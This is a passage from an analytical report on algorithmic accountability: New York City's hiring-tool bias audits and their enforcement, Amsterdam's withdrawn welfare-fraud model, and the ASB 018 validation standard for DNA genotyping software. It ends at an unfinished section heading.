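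An impact ratio does not help answer Burrows's question. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tried an interview app, answered every question in German and received 6 out of 9 for competence in English. If the app is equally wrong about everybody, its impact ratios will be close to 1. The same article reports that a tutoring company settled an EEOC case accusing it of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. A bias audit under Local Law 144 would not have revealed that either, because the law only requires auditors to compare results by sex and race.

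### Few employers published anything

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13, about 3%.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some employers may have no covered tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that their tool is out of scope, or may still be looking for an auditor. Others may have sent notices by email, put the report on a page that the students did not find, or finished an audit but withheld it because their lawyers thought publication risky. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, because only the employer knows how much weight it gives to a score, and the law offers no formal way to challenge its decision that a tool is out of scope. Wright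 and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can measure how many employers demonstrably comply but not how many fail to.

Employers have reasons to decide that the law does not cover their tools. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for a single violation at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the person suing. No federal body has promised to protect employers who publish. An employer with poor figures therefore has more to lose by publishing than one with good figures, and more reason to conclude that its decisions depend mainly on human recruiters.

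In the audit reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Vendors may have tuned their tools to clear that well-known threshold, or employers with worse figures may not have published their audits, which Wright and colleagues consider plausible. The published figures are consistent with both explanations, so they are a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

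Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. About 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had posted an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't show how many companies violated it. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register and employers posted reports in different places. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. The law requires an audit every year, but the researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

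### What the published audits show

In 53% of the 116 audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern as to which groups did worst.

The 53% is the share of audits with at least one ratio below 0.8, while the 96% is the share of all ratios above 0.8, so the two figures are compatible. An audit typically contains about 20 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will also be due to chance in small samples. A low ratio is a good reason to look more closely at a tool, but neither figure shows how many tools discriminate.

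Auditors calculated the impact ratio differently, even though it is about as simple as a fairness criterion can be. The ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed over which groups could serve as the comparison. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

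The choice of data matters more, because an audit based on some kinds of test data establishes nothing about the tool. Of the reports, 75% were based on historical data and 16% on test data, and 9% did not make the source clear. At least one auditor using test data generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores put about half of every large group above the median, so the impact ratios are close to 1 however the real tool treats people. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

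When an audit pools data from several employers, an employer can publish a ratio that mostly describes other companies, even if those companies use the same tool with different cut-off scores.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer A | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 490 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.96 |

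Employer A can post the 0.96 on its website. The law would also allow it to rely on an audit that included no data on its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. They found that the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington had posted audits of HireVue tools with many identical results. Pooled data could explain this, but the researchers could not confirm the cause.

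Pooling different jobs can hide differences in the same way, and 62% of the audits did not identify the job. A Stanford study found that tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

For tools that give scores, the median is often the wrong cut-off to audit. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men, women have a quarter of the men's chance of an interview. The audit is accurate for the median, but an employer with many applicants for each job is unlikely to interview half of them.

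Companies still advertised their audits, as HireVue had done. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Another report used traffic-light colours and showed green for every result, all based on test data. One auditor awarded passes, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had recorded a failure. The companies added these verdicts themselves, since the law has no such categories.

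### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Applicants in the United States can usually decline to state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits reported that this information was missing for some applicants. In several audits, it was missing for far more applicants than it was complete for. The law requires the auditor to count applicants with missing information but leave them out of the ratios.

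Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. Let x be the number of applicants whose sex is unknown, and assume for the moment that all of them are women. At one extreme the tool rejected every one of them, and at the other it selected them all. The women's selection rate must then lie between these limits:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

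If 400 more people had applied in the example above without giving their sex, and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 360/1,200 (30%), if none of the 400 were selected, to 760/1,200 (63.3%), if all were. Dividing by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.60 and about 1.27, compared with the published 0.90. At the upper end, women would have the higher rate and the men's ratio would be 0.79, so the same data could put either sex below four-fifths.

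In the audits that disclosed how many people they had left out, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. That doesn't mean 70% probably were, since Gerchick and colleagues say it is unlikely that everyone who withheld their sex was a woman. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 dropped to 28%. In the example, about 178 of the 400 would be women under this assumption, and the ratio would lie between 0.74 and 1.10.

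Even the 28% allows for the improbable case that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants from a group. The calculation shows that readers can't take the published ratio in many audits at face value, but it doesn't estimate how much bias exists. For the smallest groups, such as Native Hawaiians, a few missing answers make almost any ratio possible.

Unlike the public, the employer knows what the tool decided about the 400. Readers might be able to narrow the range if an auditor published the selection rate for applicants who gave no answer, but Local Law 144 requires only a count of them.

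### How the city enforced it

The Department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. To identify a breach, a job seeker would have to know that a tool scored the application and how much weight the employer gave the score. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the Department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. State auditors called 311, the city's general helpline, with questions and complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the Department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. It also reports that the Department had received extremely few complaints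 and had not looked into why. Timko and Schmidt wrote the article for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and so benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement.

The Department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same set, concerning audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. A full investigation might not confirm all 17. But the Department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so careless reviewing probably explains more of the difference than unclear rules do.

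The list of 32 came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had searched for employers with audits on their websites. Both reviews therefore covered employers that had published something and provided little information about the rest. Wright and colleagues thought in 2024 that the Department had no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows the Department to do so, but that it rarely did.

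The Department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The first point carries little weight because most complaints could not get through and nobody had examined the silent employers. The Department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, closer checks on the yearly audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where these would help. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the state had identified.

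The city's approach began to change in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In November, the law firm WilmerHale told clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement, because the Department had gained money, staff and a new division for research and data analysis. The firm names algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list any automated hiring tools they use. The Chief reported in October, in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, that the city's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. More staff could help with audits that are late, missing or badly done, but they can't do much about an employer that sincerely gives a score slightly less weight than an interview.

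### The case for the law, and possible repairs

Before 2023, outsiders had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups, beyond what companies chose to release. Local Law 144 created a public record, and much of the criticism of the law relies on it. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate their ranges only because the law makes employers disclose how many applicants they left out. They noticed the identical HireVue results because four companies had to post them. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the nation, which means the city could not learn from mistakes made elsewhere in the country. Wright and colleagues have doubts about the law, but they describe it as promising and credit it with creating a market for algorithm auditors.

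Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether New York City's audit law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

Many of the law's faults lie in its drafting. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws, and several would cost little. Employers could file each audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, in a machine-readable format, and the agency could publish all the audits on one website. Auditors could report how groups fare at every score instead of only at the median, explain whose data they pooled, and publish ranges that allow for missing answers. The law could give auditors more access to the tools, extend the comparisons to age, disability and pregnancy, and set rules for when an auditor may announce an overall verdict. It could also require employers to name the people who act on the results and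 set clear penalties for missing reports. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that all ten would be enough, partly because most tools work alongside other tools and human recruiters that the auditor doesn't examine.

The rule on scope is harder to repair. A legislature could make the duty depend on what the software does, such as ranking or rejecting applicants, rather than on how much weight the employer says it gives the result. Outsiders could then check more easily whether the law applies. But the law would also cover many simple filters, including some that only check for a required licence, and employers would object to paying for a yearly audit of each. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying helped shape the current definition, so a broader one would probably meet resistance.

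The most obvious addition is a pass mark, which would give a bad result consequences. But a compulsory minimum ratio of 0.8 would turn a rule of thumb into a test of fairness. Employers with few applicants would sometimes fail by chance, and others could pass by pooling their data with those of an employer with better results. Where groups differ in relevant qualifications, equal selection rates also conflict with other reasonable criteria, as in the dispute over COMPAS. It might be better to treat a ratio below 0.8 as the start of an inquiry. The employer would have to show that the tool predicts job performance and that the employer had looked for an alternative with a smaller gap. The four-fifths rule has had a similar role in federal enforcement.

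In July 2026 the EEOC voted to publish a proposal to stop collecting yearly workforce data by race and sex, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. New York's rules define their race and sex categories by reference to the federal report that collects this data, so the city may have to write its own. In October the agency was also close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintended discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 would still require employers to calculate impact ratios, since it never adopted that rule's threshold. Anyone who wanted to act on a low ratio would depend more on private lawsuits and on the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the city's discrimination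 law separately from the Department.

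## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: tested, corrected and withdrawn

New York lets an employer keep using a hiring tool whatever the audit shows. Amsterdam was stricter with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Its developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the model's bias. The city cancelled it in November 2023, after a trial on real applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint article is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the measurements are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment system, notes that few independent evaluations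 exist of systems that public bodies have used.

Amsterdam was careful because of a national scandal. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who received childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and according to European AI & Society Fund's *How AI-driven welfare systems are deepening inequality and poverty across Europe*, some lost their homes and some marriages broke up. The government resigned in 2021. The algorithm was only part of the cause. *Fair decision making in justice with AI*, from the Dutch research institute TNO, blames "blind adherence" to the tax authority's strict rules.

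### What the city built

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home unannounced. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019, was meant to take over the first selection so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would be justified. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people from falling into debt by having to repay excess benefits, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city forecast that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

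The developers chose an explainable boosting machine so that staff could see what raised or lowered a score. This type of model mostly adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic. It used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. A score above 0.56 marked an application as worth investigating. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. Leaving out a characteristic does not guarantee equal treatment, because the remaining ones can be more common in one group than in another.

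The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that the label its staff used, "investigation-worthy", was open to subjective interpretation. The model therefore learned to predict a staff judgement, much as COMPAS learned from arrests rather than crimes. The records also covered only people caseworkers had already flagged. More than half of those records carried the label, while caseworkers had flagged about 7% of people on benefits.

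### Which errors to equalise

Before testing for bias, the city had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
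| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second row, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across the groups. It rejected the last row, which is close to the criterion Northpointe defended, because it thought that row measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable people. As in the COMPAS dispute, no correction could equalise all the rows while the groups differed in the share of applications that deserved investigation.

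The city's choice of measure is reasonable but lenient. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. On ProPublica's measure, in the third row, they were 70% more likely. The two differ because staff judged a larger share of the non-Dutch applications in these data to be worth investigating, so the false alarms fell on a smaller share of applicants who had nothing wrong. Non-Dutch applicants with sound applications were therefore at a greater disadvantage than the city's measure suggested.

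### The bias test and the correction

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction from the model, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the existing process.

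The developers then reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had deserved investigation, and more weight to those in which a non-Western applicant had not. For Western applicants they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, so the retrained model learned less of it. Its false positive share was now almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants.

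The developers corrected only for nationality. Men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents had already fared worse than other applicants, and that gap widened. The city had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis, so only the journalists' later tests revealed this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model corrected for migrants as a whole could still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

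Even so, the corrected model looked fairer than the caseworkers and was 20% more accurate than them in internal tests. The city made both claims in the government's public Algorithm Register. Its entry, *Researchworthiness*, says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics" and selects applications better than a staff member. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still includes both statements.

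### Outside review and the recipients' council

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights. To keep staff from simply trusting the model, it gave those who checked flagged applications six questions to work through, and another employee made the final decision on each benefit.

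In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's personal data in this way was disproportionate. It also objected to the use of age as a risk factor and to the lack of transparency and democratic control over the city's algorithms.

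The city removed age and some other variables and went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, and said there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. Elected politicians had little more influence. City councillors heard about Smart Check only after years of development, in the month the pilot was due to begin.

### The pilot

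From April to August 2023, the city used Smart Check on real applications. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling, reports from the city's final evaluation that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%). Applicants could refuse this use of their data, but none did. That is weak evidence of consent, since people who need money to live on may worry that refusing would look suspicious.

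This time the model's errors fell on different groups. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged.

| | By nationality | By sex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, past applications | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal. The pilot was small, so the figure for women calls for some caution. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a gap of 22% would mean 112 women and 92 men wrongly flagged. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The city's own account, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), calls the bias analysis inconclusive, which fits the small numbers better than a finding that the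 model discriminated against women. The pilot did show that the city could not rely on the equal treatment measured on past applications.

The sources disagree about whether the model selected applications for investigation better than caseworkers did. The journalists found that it led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and that flagged applications were hardly more likely to warrant one. The city concluded in its evaluation that the model was more effective than the manual process and produced fewer false positives. The pilot was badly suited to settling this because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first selection, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. It could have made that comparison by having caseworkers select independently from the same 1,582 applications without seeing the scores.

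In early November de Zwart formally advised the city to stop, because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, though he and others wanted about another year to improve it. City councillors backed the alderman's decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

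Çapkurt objects to the alderman's stated reason, that the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". She writes that nobody can ever do that, so the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to minimise it. She is vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission that had reviewed the project, but her point holds, because no model or caseworker could meet the condition as the alderman stated it.

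### Why the earlier test misled

The model failed partly because it was trained on records in which more than half the cases deserved investigation, then applied to a population in which far fewer did. A cut-off of 0.56 suited the training records but flagged too many people in that population. The city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off, but doing so would not necessarily have removed the difference between the groups.

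The good result after reweighting was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The developers changed the model after it failed on past applications, then took its improvement on past applications as a sign that they had solved the problem. A correction that works for one year's applicants may not work for the next year's, especially when the groups are small. An auditor who relied on historical data, as most of New York's do, could have correctly reported after the reweighting that Smart Check treated nationalities almost equally.

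### Whether to have such a model at all

The Participation Council's objection did not depend on any of these measurements. The city resolved one complaint by removing age from the model, but equalising errors between groups could not resolve the complaint about proportionality, because the city would still be profiling every applicant to find a few. If 3% of the 1,582 applications in the pilot were fraudulent, or about 47, a model that caught them all while flagging 408 people would still have flagged almost eight others for each one. Some of those others would have made honest mistakes, which the city also aimed to correct, but whether that justifies profiling them is a political judgement.

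The city's account presents the consultation as a success that played "a crucial role" in development. The consultation did change the model. But the council had been asked whether to use Smart Check, and it advised against it. The city went ahead with the pilot even though the council saw no justification for it. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* advises officials to be clear from the start about what participants can influence, and notes that taking part in a design can be very different from taking part in a decision.

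De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model could be just as inaccurate as Smart Check, but a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation. A bias test does not assess a system's purpose, so it cannot compare the two projects.

Courts can sometimes rule on whether a system is allowed at all. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because it did not fairly balance the public interest against people's private lives. The government had not disclosed how the risk model worked or which indicators it used, and had not told people that it was processing their data. Amsterdam avoided some of these faults by publishing the 15 characteristics its model used and informing applicants on the form.

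The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. According to the municipality's published decision, an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. A successor body now has at most twelve seats, at least six of them held by recipients or their organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet*, 2025).

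### The case that the safeguards worked

A more favourable reading is that the city ran a trial that could fail, found a fault, and stopped before the model could affect many more people. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam also gave journalists its code. Privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, although the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

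This reading is largely right about the tests. The city set a condition, measured the result in use and accepted an embarrassing consequence, which is closer to substantive accountability than anything New York's law requires. The reading is less convincing about the people in the pilot, who faced real investigations more than a year after the recipients' council had asked the city to stop.

It also leaves out what replaced the model. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, although its own test had found their selections biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". In 2024, Groot Wassink told councillors in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen* that bias in handling applications could not be prevented entirely because everyone has it. He announced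 a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would show how often staff find problems among people nobody had suspected, which cannot be learned from the caseworkers' records or from a model trained on them. The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

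## A validation standard for DNA software used in criminal trials

DNA evidence in a criminal trial should be reliable. American crime laboratories test DNA software before using it on real cases, but the national standard for these tests does not require them to state what result would count as a failure. Amsterdam, by contrast, ended Smart Check partly because it had decided beforehand not to keep a biased model.

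### Likelihood ratios

A swab from a gun often contains DNA from several people, which an analyst may be unable to separate by eye. Since 2009, American prosecutors have increasingly relied on probabilistic genotyping software for such samples. The two leading programs are STRmix and TrueAllele. An analyst enters data from the mixed sample, the suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The program returns a likelihood ratio:

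likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed / probability of the same data if an unknown person contributed instead

Suppose a bloodstain comes from one person, the suspect's profile matches it, and one in 200 people would match by chance. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ (1/200), or 200. If, before the test, 1,000 people including the suspect were equally likely to have left the stain, about five of the others would match too, and the suspect's chance of being the source would be about one in six. A ratio of 200 therefore does not mean that the blood is 200 times more likely to be the suspect's than someone else's.

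With a mixture, the ratio also depends on the assumed number of contributors. At each tested location on the DNA, a person has two variants, one from each parent. Suppose a mixture shows variants A, B and C at one location, each variant has a frequency of 10% in the population, and the suspect has A and B. If the suspect is one of two contributors, the other person must have C and no variant other than A, B or C, which has a probability of 5%. If two unknown people left the DNA, the probability of seeing exactly these three variants is 0.36%, so the ratio is about 14. If the analyst assumes three contributors, the ratio falls to about 12. The program multiplies the ratios for different locations, so over 20 locations like this one, the two assumptions would give results differing by a factor of about 17. Real programs also use the amount of each variant and allow for missing ones.

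In casework, nobody knows how many people contributed DNA to a sample. Judge Curiel (2024), in *United States of America v. Francisco Ortiz*, explains that analysts count the variants at a location and divide by two, so six variants suggest at least three people. This can give too low a number because relatives share variants and small samples lose some.

### What ASB 018 requires

In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences reported wide-ranging faults in American forensic science and called for standards. One of the results is ASB 018, the *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), published by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) Standards Board. According to Forensic Magazine's *AAFS Publishes New Probabilistic Genotyping Standard*, forensic scientists, lawyers, academics and manufacturers gave their views during drafting.

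ASB 018 requires two rounds of testing. The developer usually runs the first, and each laboratory must then run its own tests, called internal validation, on samples from known contributors. Internal validation is a first-party audit, since the laboratory is examining a tool it wants to use.

The standard's definition of internal validation includes "the determination of limitations of the system". According to a factsheet from the Academy, these limits show which DNA profiles the program can handle effectively. For example, a laboratory that found the software reliable for up to four contributors would not use it on samples with five.

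Only provisions that use the word "shall" are mandatory, while those that use "should" are recommendations. The laboratory's own DNA technical leader reviews and approves the evidence of compliance.

### Five reports that could all pass

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined whether a laboratory could comply with ASB 018 without achieving the standard's aims. They found five internal validation reports in a public repository, all on versions of STRmix and totaling more than 280 pages. Two came from New York City's medical examiner (2016 and 2021), and the others from Colorado (2018), Palm Beach County in Florida (2019) and the Maryland State Police (2024).

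They turned the standard's "shall" provisions on internal validation into questions for assessing each report. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the most permissive reading.

| ASB 018 requires the laboratory to | Most permissive reading |
| --- | --- |
| "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Some part of the report deals with each |
| evaluate inputs that users vary | At least one experiment changes a user's input |
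| "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors | Some part of the report looks at an effect on the system |
| perform "sufficient studies" to cover variability | A test uses at least two samples and captures one source of variability |

All five reports could pass. Jin and colleagues then compared them with the standard's aims and found that they fell short at all five stages of an audit: scope, expectations, testing, judgement of the results and documentation.

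The scope of validation was often too narrow. A likelihood ratio depends on the analyst as well as the program, yet when Palm Beach and Maryland measured how well the software recognised contributors and excluded non-contributors, they gave it the true number of contributors rather than an analyst's estimate. New York's 2021 report used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Some of those samples produced false negatives, ratios that wrongly supported excluding a real contributor. The report also claimed that a trained analyst would notice odd results and rerun the program, but the laboratory had not tested this.

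ASB 018 lets a laboratory validate DNA software without measuring how many errors its analysts' own estimates cause, because the standard defines the system as software, with or without hardware, and leaves out the analyst. It also separates performance from user input. A laboratory can "address" error rates using perfect inputs, then "consider" wrong inputs by showing that the likelihood ratio rises or falls when the number of contributors entered changes.

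The standard defines validation as showing that a process meets "predetermined specifications", but no clause requires a laboratory to write any. A laboratory can "address" an error rate just by reporting it. In Maryland's tests, the rate of false positives (ratios that supported the presence of someone who did not contribute DNA) reached 1.3%, and the false negative rate reached 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", although it had not stated beforehand which rates it would accept.

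The amount of testing varied widely. Maryland measured these error rates on 17 five-person mixtures, while New York used 40 in 2021. Maryland used one four-person sample to test how much the ratio changes when the program is rerun on the same data, and New York used eight samples. All five validations checked the accuracy of the program's calculations only on samples from one person, the easiest kind, although the standard's definition also lists simple two-person mixtures. ASB 018 calls for "sufficient" studies but sets no minimum and does not require laboratories to justify their numbers. It also requires "these studies" to include samples like those in real cases, but does not make clear whether this applies to every experiment or to the validation as a whole. A laboratory can therefore put its most degraded samples in one experiment and measure error rates in another.

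The most serious gap was in how the laboratories judged their results. None of the five reports used an observed failure to limit the kinds of sample the laboratory would analyse. New York's 2016 report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". After several false negatives, Colorado advised analysts to "exhibit caution". Some laboratories decided to treat ratios in a middle range, such as 0.001 to 1,000, as inconclusive. This keeps weak false positives away from a jury, but not strong ones. The standard repeatedly refers to "limitations" but never defines the word or requires a laboratory to state the limitations it finds.

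Jin and colleagues judge the laboratories a little too harshly, because some false positives are not malfunctions. If a program calculates its ratios correctly, the ratios of unrelated people who did not contribute average 1, so some will exceed 1 by chance. But no more than one such person in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. A laboratory could write down that limit before testing and count how often the program exceeds it. Outsiders could then check a claim such as "not unexpected", the phrase New York used in 2021.

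Outsiders also lacked information. The reports described their test samples as "varying" in the amount of DNA and each contributor's share, often without giving the ranges. New York's 2016 report stated that non-contributors had received very low or zero ratios, but its charts showed several false positives, and it did not list the exact values. ASB 018 requires documentation but only recommends that laboratories record results in enough detail for others to reproduce them.

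### How far the study reaches

The study is strong evidence that the wording of ASB 018 does not rule out weak validation. It does not show that STRmix is unreliable or that most laboratories validate it badly. Jin and colleagues had only five validation reports. They would expect about 100 to exist, because STRmix's developers report that 91 American laboratories use the program.

Only Maryland's report claims to comply with ASB 018. Three of the others are older than the standard, and New York's 2021 report does not mention it. The study is therefore a weaker test of how laboratories apply the standard. But if laboratories could meet the requirements with work they had finished years earlier, the requirements did not make them do much more. The AAFS Standards Board's *ASB Standard 018, Validation Standards for Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2018) records that one commenter complained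 during drafting that the text did not apply to laboratories that had already validated their software. The final version only advises those laboratories to review their old work.

An accreditation inspector might read the clauses more strictly than Jin and colleagues did, as at least some laboratories seem to. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* lists state laboratories that counted themselves only partly compliant from October 2023 to May 2025. They had not yet implemented two provisions, including one on keeping results for outsiders to examine, which Jin and colleagues consider too weakly worded to bind anyone.

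A laboratory may also set limits outside its validation report. ASB 018 requires it to derive its interpretation protocols from its validation, a clause that Jin and colleagues did not assess. San Diego's police laboratory states in its technical manual that samples with six contributors are unsuitable. NYC OCME's *STRmix v 2.7 Probabilistic Genotyping Standard Operating Instructions* (2026) restrict the program to evidence that the laboratory has processed with one particular kit. Analysts may therefore have worked within limits even though the five reports contain none, but a reader of the reports could not tell which test results any such limit was based on.

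Two of the study's five authors, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, often testify as experts in cases involving this software, and each was a defence witness in one of the cases below. The study discloses their court work, and readers can check its quotations against the public reports. But Jin and colleagues had to infer many of the standard's aims, because the board never listed them, and a forensic laboratory might have inferred less demanding aims.

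They want the standard to require each laboratory to state the range of samples it intends to analyse, set performance criteria that the software could fail, and say who carries out each part of the work. They do not ask for a national maximum error rate. The requirement to say who does the work is there because Colorado's report appears to have come largely from STRmix's developer. They also want defence lawyers to help draft the standard, since laboratories have an interest in keeping the wording flexible.

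### Compliance as evidence in court

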